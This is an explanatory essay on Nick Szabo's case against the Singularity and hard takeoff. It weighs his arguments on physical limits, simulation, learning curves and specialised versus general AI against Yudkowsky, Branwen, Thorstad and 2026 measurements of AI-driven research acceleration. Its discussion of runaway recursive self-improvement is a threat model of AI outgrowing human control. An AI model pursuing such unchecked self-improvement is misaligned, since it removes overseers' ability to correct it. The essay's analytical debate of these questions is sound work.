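# Nick Szabo's case against the Singularity and hard takeoff

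## Nick Szabo and the idea he argued against

Nick Szabo is an American computer scientist and legal scholar who argued in 2011 and 2012 against the Singularity, the supposed point at which machines smarter than people change the world faster or further than anyone can foresee. He expected software to eventually take over nearly all intellectual work, but he denied that this would happen through a runaway process or that any single moment would divide history into before and after.

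Szabo took a degree in computer science at the University of Washington in 1989 and later a law degree at George Washington University, and his best-known idea combines the two subjects. Szabo (1996), in *Smart Contracts*, started from the legal idea of a contract as a set of promises that the parties agree to. A smart contract is software that carries out those terms automatically, somewhat as a vending machine releases a drink when someone inserts the right coins. Bitcoin Magazine traces the idea partly to his reading of the economist Friedrich Hayek, whom he later cited again when writing about AI. In a passage that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Nick Szabo’s blog* (2005), he named the history of institutions as one of his main interests and mentioned many years of work in computer network security.

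He had also worked with evolutionary algorithms, extensively by his own account. These algorithms keep a population of candidate solutions, score each with a "fitness function", and breed the next generation from the best. Much of his doubt about what machines can learn comes from that experience.

Szabo knew the believers well because he had been one of the Extropians, libertarian technology enthusiasts who argued on a mailing list in the 1990s about life extension, space settlement, digital money and superhuman machines. The Observer (1995) described them as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, researchers and libertarians. *A double feature on the extropians*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, lists Szabo among the prominent members, along with three people who later shaped the debate over AI risk: Eliezer Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and Robin Hanson. In 1995 Szabo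 and six other Extropians predicted dates for developments such as indefinite lifespans and self-reproducing machines that consume asteroids. He also wrote for the group's magazine, *Extropy*, which published an earlier version of his smart contracts article.

In an interview with McCormack (2019), *Nick Szabo on Cypherpunks, Money and Bitcoin*, Szabo recalled a "libertarian futurist group", almost certainly the same one. Through it he met Tim May, a founder of the cypherpunks, a group that wrote and spread cryptographic software. May also doubted the Singularity. In a comment on Szabo's 2011 post, he recalled writing an essay called "Rapture of the Future" for the Extropians in about 1993, when friends expected the Singularity within twenty years. Others on the list had reservations about curve-fitting. In *PREDICTION*, Sullivan (1996) reminded fellow subscribers that even Moore's law, the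 regular doubling of the number of components on a chip, had first put the doubling period at twelve months and later at eighteen.

### The Singularity and its sources

The core of the idea is older than the name. In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine would be better at it than people are. It would design a better machine, which would design a better one again, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Much of the later dispute is about a gap in his argument. Even if a machine can design a better successor, the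 successor may be only slightly better, and the next step may take a long time. If each improvement is much harder to find than the last, the series slows down.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name at a symposium sponsored by NASA. In *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, Vinge (1993) predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He named four routes to it: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, interfaces so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the brain.

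Vinge expected the change to be fast because of an analogy with evolution. Natural selection has to try things out in the world, while people can run a "what if" in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations faster still would be as far ahead of people as people are of animals. The new era might arrive over "a month or two (or a day or two)". In *The Technological Singularity*, a talk from January 2011, Vinge (2011) made a looser forecast, saying it seemed plausible that technology could "in the fairly near future" produce creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative dimension.

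Hard takeoff is the most abrupt form of the intelligence explosion, a climb from roughly human level to far beyond it in days or months, too fast for society to respond. Yudkowsky defended it at length in a 2008 debate with the economist Hanson on the blog Overcoming Bias. Yudkowsky argued that people had accumulated knowledge for millennia while their brains stayed much the same. He argued that an AI that could rewrite its own program would improve its ability to find further improvements, so its gains would feed back in a way that human gains never had. One project might then pull ahead of the rest of the world.

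Hanson answered with an argument from economic history. Farming and industry had each sped up growth enormously, yet no single village or firm had outgrown everyone else, because useful innovations are mostly small and numerous, and people trade and copy them. Hanson did think that software copies of human brains could make the economy double in weeks or months, but he disagreed with Yudkowsky about whether one machine could produce such growth alone. On that point Szabo, who also reasoned from trade and the division of labour, is much closer to Hanson.

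### Three claims under one word

The *FAI FAQ draft*, an introduction to "Friendly AI" (powerful AI whose goals are safe for people), separates three meanings of "Singularity", following a distinction Yudkowsky drew in 2007.

*Accelerating change* is the claim that technology improves at a rising rate and will continue to do so. The *event horizon* is the claim that prediction has a limit, because nobody can foresee what minds greater than their own will do. The *intelligence explosion* is Good's feedback loop, in which machines improve machines.

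Somebody can accept one of these ideas and reject the others. A smooth trend in computing power would let a forecaster predict the next decade's machines, which is hard to reconcile with the event horizon. An explosion could begin after decades of stagnation if one good idea set it off. And the future might become opaque for reasons unrelated to AI. Vinge held all three ideas together, though he called superhumanity "the essence of the Singularity". Popular usage has blurred them ever since. In 2014, Wikipedia's *Technological singularity* defined the term both by the arrival of superintelligence and by the failure of prediction. Marcus still had to address the senses separately in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* before he could reject the suggestion that the event had already happened.

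By 2011 the idea also had institutions. Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence in 2000 with the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins, and it was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in 2013. According to Wikipedia (2011), the institute aimed to work towards a self-improving Friendly AI, and its writers held that an AI able to improve its own design would rapidly lead to superintelligence. The same article described "Singularitarians" as believing that reaching the Singularity swiftly and safely was the best way to reduce the risk of human extinction. So the people Szabo had in mind were asking for work and money as well as making a forecast.

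### Szabo's texts

Szabo's main statement on the subject is a 2011 blog post, "The Singularity". He began by saying that a number of his friends had "gotten wrapped up in a movement" of that name. When a reader asked why he cared, he answered that he mostly hadn't until the night before, and that certain friends kept filling conversations with bad analogies and vague hypotheticals. He preferred to study things that had actually happened, such as law, technology and history, and thought this gave him a better grasp of what might happen next. He had argued in the post that specialised machines would beat a general one in the marketplace, and in the long exchange of comments that followed he added a more exact argument based on the running times of algorithms.

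"Pascal's Scams" followed in July 2012. It is about movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes with huge stakes. Szabo also argued with readers of LessWrong, the forum that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing, under the name nickLW. He wrote at least some of those comments after the July post, since they defend its tests. He said his outlook rested "far more on accumulated knowledge and far less on superficial hyper-rationality". He objected to the certainty with which people there discussed what he called an imaginary construct. He replied to the suggestion that ideal reasoners should not disagree by saying that his ideal reasoners did, "even with themselves".

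These texts predate the turn to deep learning that followed the success of AlexNet, an image-recognition network, in the autumn of 2012. A reader later came back to the 2011 post to ask whether advances by Google's DeepMind had made Szabo re-evaluate his position. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so the reader asked this at least three years after the post. The question is the last substantive comment in the stored copy of the thread, which shows no answer from Szabo.

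### What he granted

Szabo conceded more to the other side than his tone suggests. He called the idea that computers can help make themselves smarter "by no means off the wall". They had been doing so since the first compiler, which translates a programmer's code into machine instructions, and the first circuit-design software. Engineers use existing computers to design new ones, which then run the design software faster. He also allowed that growth may look exponential or even faster for a time, that it may end up much faster than it is today, and that AI may speed up the economy as a whole.

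The mathematical sense of "singularity" involves growth faster than exponential. In exponential growth, the doubling time stays fixed. If it instead halves each time, the first doubling might take two years, the next one year, and the next six months. Infinitely many doublings would then fit into four years, since 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4, and the curve would have no finite value at the end of the fourth year. No physical process completes such a series. Szabo therefore stressed the words "for a time", because he expected every such curve to bend into an S-curve, levelling off as it meets a limit. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer who took the other side in the comments, did not claim a real infinity either, and could think of only one person near the movement who had, the physicist Frank Tipler.

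Both sides accept that computers help to improve computers, but they disagree about whether this loop can run without people. Vinge recognized that his forecast might fail on this point. He wrote that if nobody managed to automate the design work behind better hardware, performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s, and people would have very powerful machines but no runaway improvement.

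After these concessions, Szabo called the Singularity incoherent and "basically a religious idea". Several commenters objected. One replied that it takes no religious belief to think that people will build a general intelligence able to understand and improve its own design, or run a copy of a human brain on faster hardware, and that either would dramatically alter the human future. Szabo's technical arguments bear on those two propositions, but the charge of religion does not. The technical arguments would be just as strong if every singularitarian, his word for those who expect the Singularity and want to prepare for it or bring it about, were sober-minded.

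### Whether an unpredictable future is anything new

Szabo also objected to the word "Singularity" itself. The roboticist Rodney Brooks had called the Singularity a period, not a point in time, and Szabo asked why it should then be called a singularity. If the term means a point past which nobody can predict, he argued, then the stock market is "an ongoing, rolling singularity", and so are most aspects of the weather and many quantum events. He added that futurists are bad at predicting the future anyway, so an unpredictable future would be nothing new.

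Branwen thought this plainly wrong about markets and weather. Share prices have a long-run rate of appreciation, and their swings follow a known pattern in which extreme moves are more common than a bell curve would predict. People who argue over global warming disagree within a range of perhaps zero to five degrees. In both cases the models do far better than a maximum-entropy guess, which assumes no knowledge and spreads belief evenly over every possibility. Vinge claimed that beyond the Singularity we are reduced to exactly that guess, even about whether there will be humans, whether one power will rule everything, or whether the whole thing will fizzle and bring only minor improvements in technology.

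Branwen is right about the examples. Anyone with a share index's past prices can work out how often it falls by a tenth in a week, so they know the range of likely moves even though they don't know where the index will stand next Tuesday. Vinge was talking about being unable to predict even the range of outcomes.

Szabo had better examples, which he used in reply to another commenter, who had compared the Singularity to the invention of language because no one living before it could have imagined life after it. Szabo asked how many people in the 1440s envisioned a society in which most people could read, and how many in the early 1950s foresaw life after the sexual revolution. Forecasters in these cases lacked the right categories as well as the right numbers. Such changes were "unpredictably unpredictable, not predictably unpredictable", and they were qualitative and developed over time,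 with no singular point. Branwen's remark about price distributions does not answer this. Another reader, Emile, offered a partial answer, that the time it takes for the future to become baffling seems to be shrinking, since a traveller from 1600 would have been less surprised by 1650 than one from 1960 by 2010. Szabo partly agreed, saying that society was probably still on the rising part of its curve, or not far enough past the bend for anyone to notice a slowdown.

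Total unpredictability is also an awkward claim for the movement. If nothing can be known about the world after the Singularity, nobody has reason to think one preparation will turn out better than another, and a commenter in the thread called the Singularity Institute's programme self-refuting for that reason. Branwen's answer was that people who want a better forecast must intervene and make it come true. But that assumes some actions now have foreseeable effects later. Vinge did not hold the extreme view consistently either, since he predicted that competition would favour machines with fewer built-in restraints.

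The remaining case for an event horizon depends on speed. People in 1500 could not have described 1900, but they and their descendants had four centuries to replace their old models, a few at a time. Models fail all at once only if change happens faster than people can revise them, and that would take something like the runaway that Good and Vinge described.

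## Limits on growth and on what machines can learn

Szabo expected no runaway because physical limits must eventually make growth in computing level off. He also thought that, until then, machines would learn slowly about anything they could not simulate or read.

### The physical ceiling

Under known physics, how much information a civilisation can process depends on how many particles it can reach. Nothing travels faster than light, so the reachable region is at most a sphere whose radius grows in proportion to time and whose volume grows with the cube of time. Exponential growth eventually overtakes any cubic growth. Between year 100 and year 200 of such an expansion, the volume grows eightfold, while a quantity that doubles every two years grows by a factor of about a million billion. Szabo therefore expected every exponential in computing to bend into an S-curve. He expected growth to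 be slower than even the cubic rate, because space is mostly empty.

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) uses world population to show what can go wrong when people extend a steep curve. Population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a famous 1960 model predicted that it would reach infinity by 2026. In 2019, the United Nations projected that it would level off at around 11 billion by 2100.

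Branwen accepted that computing has a limit, but thought it so high that "it might as well be infinite". He cited a calculation from *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, by the MIT engineer Seth Lloyd. A system with average energy *E* can perform at most 2*E*/πħ elementary logical operations a second, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. If a one-kilogram computer could use its entire mass as energy, *E* would be *mc*², about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules, and the limit would be 5.4258 × 10⁵⁰ operations a second.

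A kilogram of today's AI hardware performs roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second. Lloyd's limit is about 5 × 10³⁵ times higher, or 119 doublings, which would take almost 240 years at one doubling every two years. This comparison is rough, since one arithmetic operation contains many elementary ones, but a thousandfold error would change the answer by only ten doublings. Even if the real ceiling were 10¹⁸ times lower than Lloyd's, about sixty doublings would remain.

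So Branwen is right that the laws of physics leave plenty of room for growth, though Lloyd warned that nothing guarantees engineers will ever reach these limits. Szabo's better point was that practical limits come much earlier. His example was processor speed, which Tim May, who had worked at Intel, explained in the same thread. At around 5 gigahertz the transistors never fully switch off, so manufacturers went back to about 3 to 3.5 gigahertz and continued to increase computing power by putting more processors on each chip. That was enough for AI, because the arithmetic in a neural network divides easily among many processors. According to a November 2026 entry in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a list of the research group's findings, computing capacity grew 2.6-fold in a year.

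### What a program can test

Szabo also argues that an evolutionary algorithm improves only if its fitness function, the test that scores each candidate, scores better candidates above worse ones. To evolve an electronic circuit, for instance, the program runs each design through a circuit simulator, and the fitness function compares the simulated output with the output the engineer wants. If the simulator models circuits inaccurately, the program will breed designs that work only in the simulator.

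John Koza, a pioneer of genetic programming (the evolution of computer programs), had some success with circuits because engineers can simulate them accurately. Szabo counted about twenty useful inventions that Koza had found in about twenty years, mostly in electronics. Szabo thought simulations of most other things were so incomplete that the results were usually useless. He therefore expected improvements to be "much greater in simulable arenas and much smaller in others", where they would come only as fast as people improved the simulations.

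He applied the same reasoning to self-improvement. Suppose someone wants to evolve a better genetic programming system. To score one candidate system, the computer has to run it and see what it evolves, because there is no shortcut for predicting the result. If a run tests 1,000 programs in each of 100 generations, it needs 100,000 evaluations. Testing as many candidate systems would take 100,000 such runs, or ten billion evaluations. Even then, the candidates would have been tested only on the problems chosen for those runs.

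Szabo called this kind of self-improvement "useless", but his argument shows only that it takes a lot of resources. AI developers face the same difficulty, since nobody knows exactly how good a large model will be before training it. They avoid much of it by testing changes on small models and extrapolating. Szabo also mentioned an exception that turned out to matter more than he thought. He wrote that a computer with the right algorithm could rediscover Kepler's laws from orbital data in seconds. It would not need to simulate the solar system, because astronomers had already recorded the planets' motions.

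### Learning from text

Szabo doubted that machines could use most of what people have recorded. He wrote that almost all the data in a store of knowledge such as Wikipedia was "to a computer nearly meaningless", and compared the computer to a Helen Keller who had also lost most of her sense of touch. In his view, people found the output of software just as hard to read, which was why programmers spent most of their time on user interfaces and on getting data into usable form.

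Language models have made this claim outdated. Software cuts a large body of text into short pieces called tokens. The model, a network with billions of adjustable numbers, assigns a probability to every possible next token. The training program then adjusts these numbers slightly to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. After many repetitions the model has learned spelling and common phrases, and to improve further it has to learn more than that. For example, a model can better predict the last word of "Water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain because the air pressure is lower" if it has captured something about pressure and boiling.

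Nobody has to label the text, because the program predicts each next word from the words before it, and the prediction can be checked against the word that actually follows. This provides a test of success without a simulation of the world. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate that by January 2025 OpenAI's o3 model could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice exam in physics, chemistry and biology at PhD level. Machines can therefore make use of the text, which is what Szabo's argument was about, though philosophers can still dispute whether such a model understands what it reads.

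A weaker form of Szabo's claim still holds. Text contains only what people thought to write down, including their mistakes, and predicting that text well is not enough for a model to determine which of two untried ideas will work. The model or somebody else still has to run a test.

### Learning curves and falling costs

Szabo also argued that doubling a machine's computing power does not double its abilities, because "learning curves are typically logarithmic". He cited chatbots as evidence. Computing power had doubled many times since ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that some people treated as human, but he thought the proportion of people who could see through a chatbot had probably hardly changed.

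Chatbots have since improved enormously, but research on language models supports him about the shape of the curve. Prediction error falls as a power of the amount of computing used in training, and early measurements put the exponent at about 0.05:

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

Cutting the error by 10% takes (1/0.9)²⁰, or about 8, times as much compute. A second 10% cut takes another factor of 8, and halving the error takes 2²⁰, or about a million, times as much. Thorstad cites a survey by Thompson and colleagues that found a similar pattern in chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In each field, exponential increases in computing power had brought only linear gains in performance.

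However, Roodman and Bye, writing for Epoch AI, found that the cost of reaching a fixed benchmark score has fallen about 13-fold a year. The o3 result cost about 30 cents a question, and less than 18 months later another OpenAI model matched it for 0.04 cents. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites other estimates, including one of 10-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level of performance, and another of only about 3-fold on a mathematics benchmark.

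These are prices for running a finished model, while the error formula is about training one, so the two rates can't simply be weighed against each other. But they suggest how diminishing returns and fast progress can coexist. If ability rises with the logarithm of computing, and the computing that a dollar buys grows exponentially, ability rises at a steady rate. That could transform an economy within a couple of decades without any runaway. For a runaway, costs would have to fall faster and faster as the machines improved. Roodman and Bye found that, at any one level of performance, the fall in price slowed instead, from 75-fold a year at first to 4.7-fold a year two years later. However, developers keep reaching new levels, where the fast phase starts again.

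The writer Ramez Naam later made diminishing returns an explicit argument against hard takeoff. If the difficulty of designing a mind grows with the square of its intelligence, an AI twice as capable as its human designers could produce a successor only √2 (about 1.4) times as capable as the humans, or 70% of its own level. In his reply to Naam, *Complexity no Bar to AI*, Branwen points out that this calculation holds resources fixed, whereas a capable AI could obtain more computers. He adds that a small advantage on each task can compound into a large one. He also notes that chess and Go are hard in the theoretical sense that such arguments rely on, yet machines beat people at both without solving either game exactly.

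### Who pays for the hardware

May's objection was economic. He wrote that Moore's law had never been automatic, because each generation of chips had to sell well enough to pay for the next generation of factories. A factory cost under $20 million around 1970 and more than $5 billion in 2011. If costs kept doubling every two years, he expected a factory to cost $20 billion within several years, and he doubted that people buying game consoles or Wall Street firms trying to trade nanoseconds faster would pay for it. Progress on supersonic airliners had stalled for a similar reason.

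May's own figures imply that the cost of a factory doubled about every five years, not every two. It rose from $20 million to $5 billion in about forty years, a factor of 250, or about eight doublings. At that rate, a factory would cost $20 billion around 2021. This is roughly consistent with the chipmaker TSMC's 2024 estimate that its three planned factories in Arizona would cost more than $65 billion, an average of over $20 billion each.

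May was wrong about whether anyone would pay. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, a typical one-gigawatt AI data centre costs $38 billion up front, almost twice as much as the factory May thought nobody would fund. Epoch AI also estimates that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, up from $433 million in the whole of 2023. Investors supply part of this money in the hope of later profits. Nils Lehr, a reader of Roodman and Bye's article, suggested that AI prices have fallen partly because companies sell at a loss. If so, May's question has only been postponed, and spending could still flatten if the profits don't come.

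### The case for a runaway

Yudkowsky makes the fullest argument for the other side in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013). He and Thorstad, in a later paper, disagree about how much further improvement each improvement in intelligence makes possible, although Yudkowsky was not replying to Szabo and Thorstad was not defending him.

Yudkowsky explains this with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each fission released neutrons that could cause further fissions. The average number of new neutrons each neutron produces is called *k*. The reaction dies out if *k* is below 1 and grows exponentially if it is above 1. The Chicago reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its reaction doubled only every two minutes because a small share of the neutrons came out after a delay. Without the delay, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second at the same *k*. The speed of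 a chain reaction therefore depends on how long each round takes as well as on *k*.

In AI, a *k* below 1 gives a "fizzle", in which logarithmic returns use up each gain. A *k* slightly above 1 gives growth like that of the world economy, the view Yudkowsky attributes to Hanson. An explosion needs a *k* well above 1 and short rounds. Yudkowsky expected short rounds because an AI could rewrite its own software or rent existing computers. With returns reinvested, an investment that earns a tenth of a percent every hour grows more than 6,000-fold in a year, far more than one that returns 100-fold at the end of the year. Relying on software and existing computers also answers May's objection, since the AI needs no new chip factory until late in the process.

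Yudkowsky relies on human evolution as evidence for the size of the return. Natural selection did not need ten times as long for each improvement in the brains of human ancestors. Those brains also grew to about four times the size of a chimpanzee's while becoming more efficient. If extra thinking had brought sharply diminishing returns, he argues, the better design would have led to a smaller brain that did the same thinking and used less energy. The inference is reasonable but limited to blind selection working on brains, and Yudkowsky grants that the difficulty curve for engineers is almost certainly different. He also says that his model makes only vague, qualitative predictions.

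Thorstad replies that good ideas become harder to find. Drug companies got over forty approved drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. He argues that smarter researchers would still face this problem because the easy discoveries have already been made. He adds that a single bottleneck can slow a whole process. If nine-tenths of the process became instantaneous and the rest took as long as before, the process would run only ten times faster.

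Thorstad's example of Moore's law supports his case less than it seems to. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip every two years took 18 times as much research effort in 2014 as in 1971, but spread over about 21 doublings, that is only 14% more effort for each one. If every doubling in computing power had made automated researchers even 15% more productive, they could have kept up the pace without additional people. Thorstad's stronger objection is that ability grows much more slowly than hardware improves. The number of transistors on the best chips rose 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, and hardly anyone would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. The dispute therefore depends on how much improving an AI improves its ability to do research, which people can now begin to measure.

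### Evidence from AI research

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, measured "time horizons" for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that it completes half the time. The horizon was about one hour in March 2025. By November 2026, public models reached up to 27 hours on new and harder tasks, and the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. Before 2024 it took more than seven months to double. A feedback loop would shorten the doubling time, but so would a one-off surge of spending on a new training method.

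More direct evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), for which Anthropic gave the evaluators internal data and access to staff. Mowshowitz (2026) summarises the main findings in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and AI's own contribution to research probably explained most of the increase. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of it.

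In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate was based on ratings from Anthropic's own models. The company had also relied on weak evidence in an earlier risk report, which METR (2026) criticised in May for using a staff survey with a small sample and poorly framed questions.

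Google DeepMind, by contrast, found no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). About 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. Yet Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the laboratory's leaders, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its recent gains in an interview reported by The News International in late November. The October finding is better evidence for the period it covers because it was based on a capability index, while the interview gave only his judgement.

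Writing code is only one step in research. Kwa, a METR researcher giving his own opinion, reasoned that if the other steps were a strict bottleneck and took half of a researcher's time, even instantaneous coding could only double the amount of useful code. A much larger rise in output therefore suggests either that the bottleneck is not strict or that people are running less valuable experiments because code is easier to produce. One participant in the discussion described the second possibility, in which a team tests more product ideas but finds good ones about as often as before.

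A twofold speed-up is far from a hard takeoff, and it fits Szabo's concession that computers help improve computers. But he was confident that "no runaway is in store", and METR's failure to find a bottleneck supports that confidence less than he would have expected.

### Where answers can be checked

His argument about simulation has held up better. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) summarises an account in MIT Technology Review, which attributed recent gains in coding and mathematics to reinforcement learning, or training by trial and reward. The method works well in those fields because software can check the answers. It works less well on tasks where success is hard to define or slow to appear, such as choosing a new research direction. METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the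 evaluations useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

A similar gap appears in ordinary office work. Epoch AI gave six models, including the two that ranked highest on its capabilities index, real tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

The pattern has exceptions. Games are the easiest environments to simulate, but Roodman and Bye found that costs fell more slowly on game-based puzzles (7- to 10-fold a year) than in mathematics (16- to 19-fold). Generated images improved without any program that could certify a picture as realistic. According to Epoch AI, American adults recognised pictures from early versions of the image generator Midjourney in about 71% of cases. With image generators that came out in 2025 or later, their success rate fell to 54%, which is close to guessing. Image generators, like text models,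 learned from a large collection of human examples, where Szabo expected a simulation to be needed. Kinniment and colleagues also found models improving on tasks that are hard to score.

Szabo's prediction about where progress comes fastest is roughly right, but it is a weaker reason to rule out runaway improvement than he assumed. Much of the work of improving AI is writing software and making training more efficient, and a computer can test both by running the code and measuring the result. People are still better at deciding which experiments are worth running, so machines would have to learn that too before AI could keep improving itself without them.

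## Specialised programs against general intelligence

In *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal’s Scams*, a LessWrong thread about his 2012 post, Szabo gave his "main reason" for doubting that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would have extreme consequences. An AGI is a machine able to learn and do most intellectual tasks that people can. A specialised algorithm handles one kind of problem and uses what its programmer knows about that problem. Szabo held that specialised algorithms are "generally far superior to general ones", for reasons of both economics and computer science.

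### The market for software

Szabo pointed out that people had been building intelligence into machines one piece at a time. Calculators took over arithmetic, the mainframes of the 1950s and 1960s took over accounting formulas, and later programs took over typesetting. Each of these abilities had its own period of rapid growth, but intelligence in general never did. In 1900, people saw quick mental arithmetic as one of the main signs of intelligence. Few people now object to machines doing quadrillions of sums for each one that a person does.

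Szabo expected this to continue because of the division of labour. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), Adam Smith described a workshop where ten men divided up the steps of pin-making and made 48,000 pins a day, when a man working alone might not have made twenty. Smith also argued that the size of the market limits how far people can specialise. For example, a porter can make a living in a large town but not in a village, where there aren't enough loads to carry. Szabo inferred that programs would become narrower as the software economy grew.

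Szabo took from Hayek the idea that useful knowledge is scattered among people who each know their own circumstances, so no central planner could collect it all. A general machine would be in the planner's position. Quadrillions of specialised programs would already be at work when it arrived, and it would see only a small part of the world and learn about it slowly. Szabo thought it would at best become one more specialised program.

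The analogy with Smith is weaker than it looks. Smith attributed much of the gain from specialisation to practice and to the time workers save by not changing tasks. Software with two skills can switch between them instantly, and copying it costs almost nothing.

Smith's point about market size even counts against Szabo's argument. Suppose a specialised program costs $100,000 to write and saves its user $10 each time. It pays for itself only after 10,000 uses, so nobody will write one for a task that comes up fifty times a year. Much office work consists of such tasks. A general machine can do them, even if it does each one worse than a purpose-built program would.

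### AIXI and the cost of generality

Szabo thought the theory of computation proved that what Smith and Hayek had observed about economies also holds for intelligence. His proof concerns AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical model of an ideal general learner, which no computer can run exactly.

AIXI describes an agent that repeatedly takes an action and then receives an observation and a reward. The agent knows nothing about its environment in advance, so every possible computer program counts as a hypothesis about how that environment works. The agent discards the programs that conflict with what it has observed so far. Each remaining program *q* gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)), where ℓ(*q*) is its length in bits. A 10-bit program has a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one in a million, so simple explanations count for most. The agent then chooses the action that begins the plan with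 the highest value of

sum over all remaining programs *q* of 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) × (future reward that *q* predicts)

No computer can calculate this sum. To use a program as a hypothesis, the agent has to know the program's output, but some programs run forever without producing any. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can identify all of them.

Hutter therefore also described a version that limits the programs it searches to a maximum length *l* and a maximum running time *t* per action. Each program chooses actions and estimates its future reward, with a proof that it never overestimates. The agent runs them all and follows the one with the highest estimate. Since there are roughly 2^*l* programs, each action takes time proportional to *t* × 2^*l*.

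If *l* is 100 bits, about the length of a twelve-letter word, there are about 1.3 × 10³⁰ programs. To produce just one action, a computer that performs 10¹⁸ steps a second would need 40,000 years to run them all for a single step each, and every extra bit would double that time.

Szabo stated this bound slightly wrong. He wrote that the time is exponential in "the size of the analyzed environment", but Hutter's exponent is the maximum length of the programs, which the designer sets in advance. A huge environment can follow short rules. Go, for example, has about 10¹⁷⁰ legal positions, but its rules fit on a page. Branwen objected that the exponent was the complexity of the environment, meaning the length of the shortest program that reproduces it, and that this might be very small. Branwen was closer, but the limit is on the length of the program that chooses the actions, and a short program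 that chooses well may take an enormous amount of time to run. Szabo himself wrote "complexity" in a comment on Hanson's blog. The correction doesn't make AIXI practical, since almost any useful program is much longer than 100 bits.

The calculation shows how much work it takes to search without knowing anything about the problem. Someone who has to guess a number between 1 and a million, and hears only "right" or "wrong", may need a million guesses. If the answers are "higher" and "lower", twenty guesses are enough. Szabo was right that efficiency comes from this kind of knowledge, but the knowledge needn't be about one narrow task. The software that trains a neural network calculates which small changes to the network's numbers would reduce the error, rather than trying out networks one by one. The same method works for text, images and computer code.

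Practical general learners therefore lie between AIXI and a typesetting program, and Hutter's bound doesn't apply to them. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a later LessWrong post, makes a similar point about the "no free lunch" theorems, which show that no computable learner does well in every possible environment. People only need a learner that does well in most of the environments they care about.

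### The replies

Branwen argued that AIXI would become specialised as its observations ruled out more and more environments. Szabo answered that AIXI would learn so slowly that it "can't even start the race" against the specialised programs already in use.

Branwen then pointed out that a general machine only has to earn enough to pay for the resources it uses, as people already do, and doesn't have to beat everyone. A person sees a tiny part of the world, understands little of what happens inside a computer, and does worse than a few simple equations at many tasks. Yet people use specialised tools profitably by trying them and keeping what works. Branwen asked why a machine couldn't learn to use the same tools as well as people do, and then better.

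Szabo replied that people are not general learners either, but bundles of special techniques, some inherited and others picked up from parents, school and work. He granted that they are "much more general than the tools to be sure". This is a fair answer about AIXI, but in giving it Szabo concedes most of what matters about AGI. A machine with a bundle of techniques as broad as a person's, and the ability to acquire more, would be an AGI by the usual definition. Emile had made this point earlier in the 2011 thread. Whatever people call it, a machine that can program, interpret statistics and run a business as well as an average person would change the economy.

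In the LessWrong thread, one reader argued that a general AI could choose or invent a specialised algorithm whenever it needed one, while people with only a collection of algorithms would have to choose for themselves, and might choose badly. Szabo answered that choosing algorithms is itself a specialty, and that skill at it in one field often doesn't carry over to another. He expected many kinds of specialised choosers. Markets would choose among them, as they do today, with nobody in charge.

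Another reader thought the human economy already proved that a general process can absorb specialised ones. Suppose engineers understood the part of the economy that still depends on human thought and communication well enough to reproduce it in software, and gave the software some money and education to start with. Szabo would have to explain why its businesses would lose to people's. The economy is weak evidence about what a single machine could do, since it consists of billions of people and their institutions. But it shows general abilities and specialised tools working well together, and Szabo gave no reason why the general abilities must always be human.

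A larger gap in his argument is that a specialised program can outperform a general intelligence only if somebody has written it. A reader asked whether many useful algorithms remained undiscovered because people are not very good at inventing them. If so, an AGI might arrive while people were still doing many jobs, including inventing algorithms. The reader's example of such an AGI was a copy of the mathematician John von Neumann's mind running at ten times human speed.

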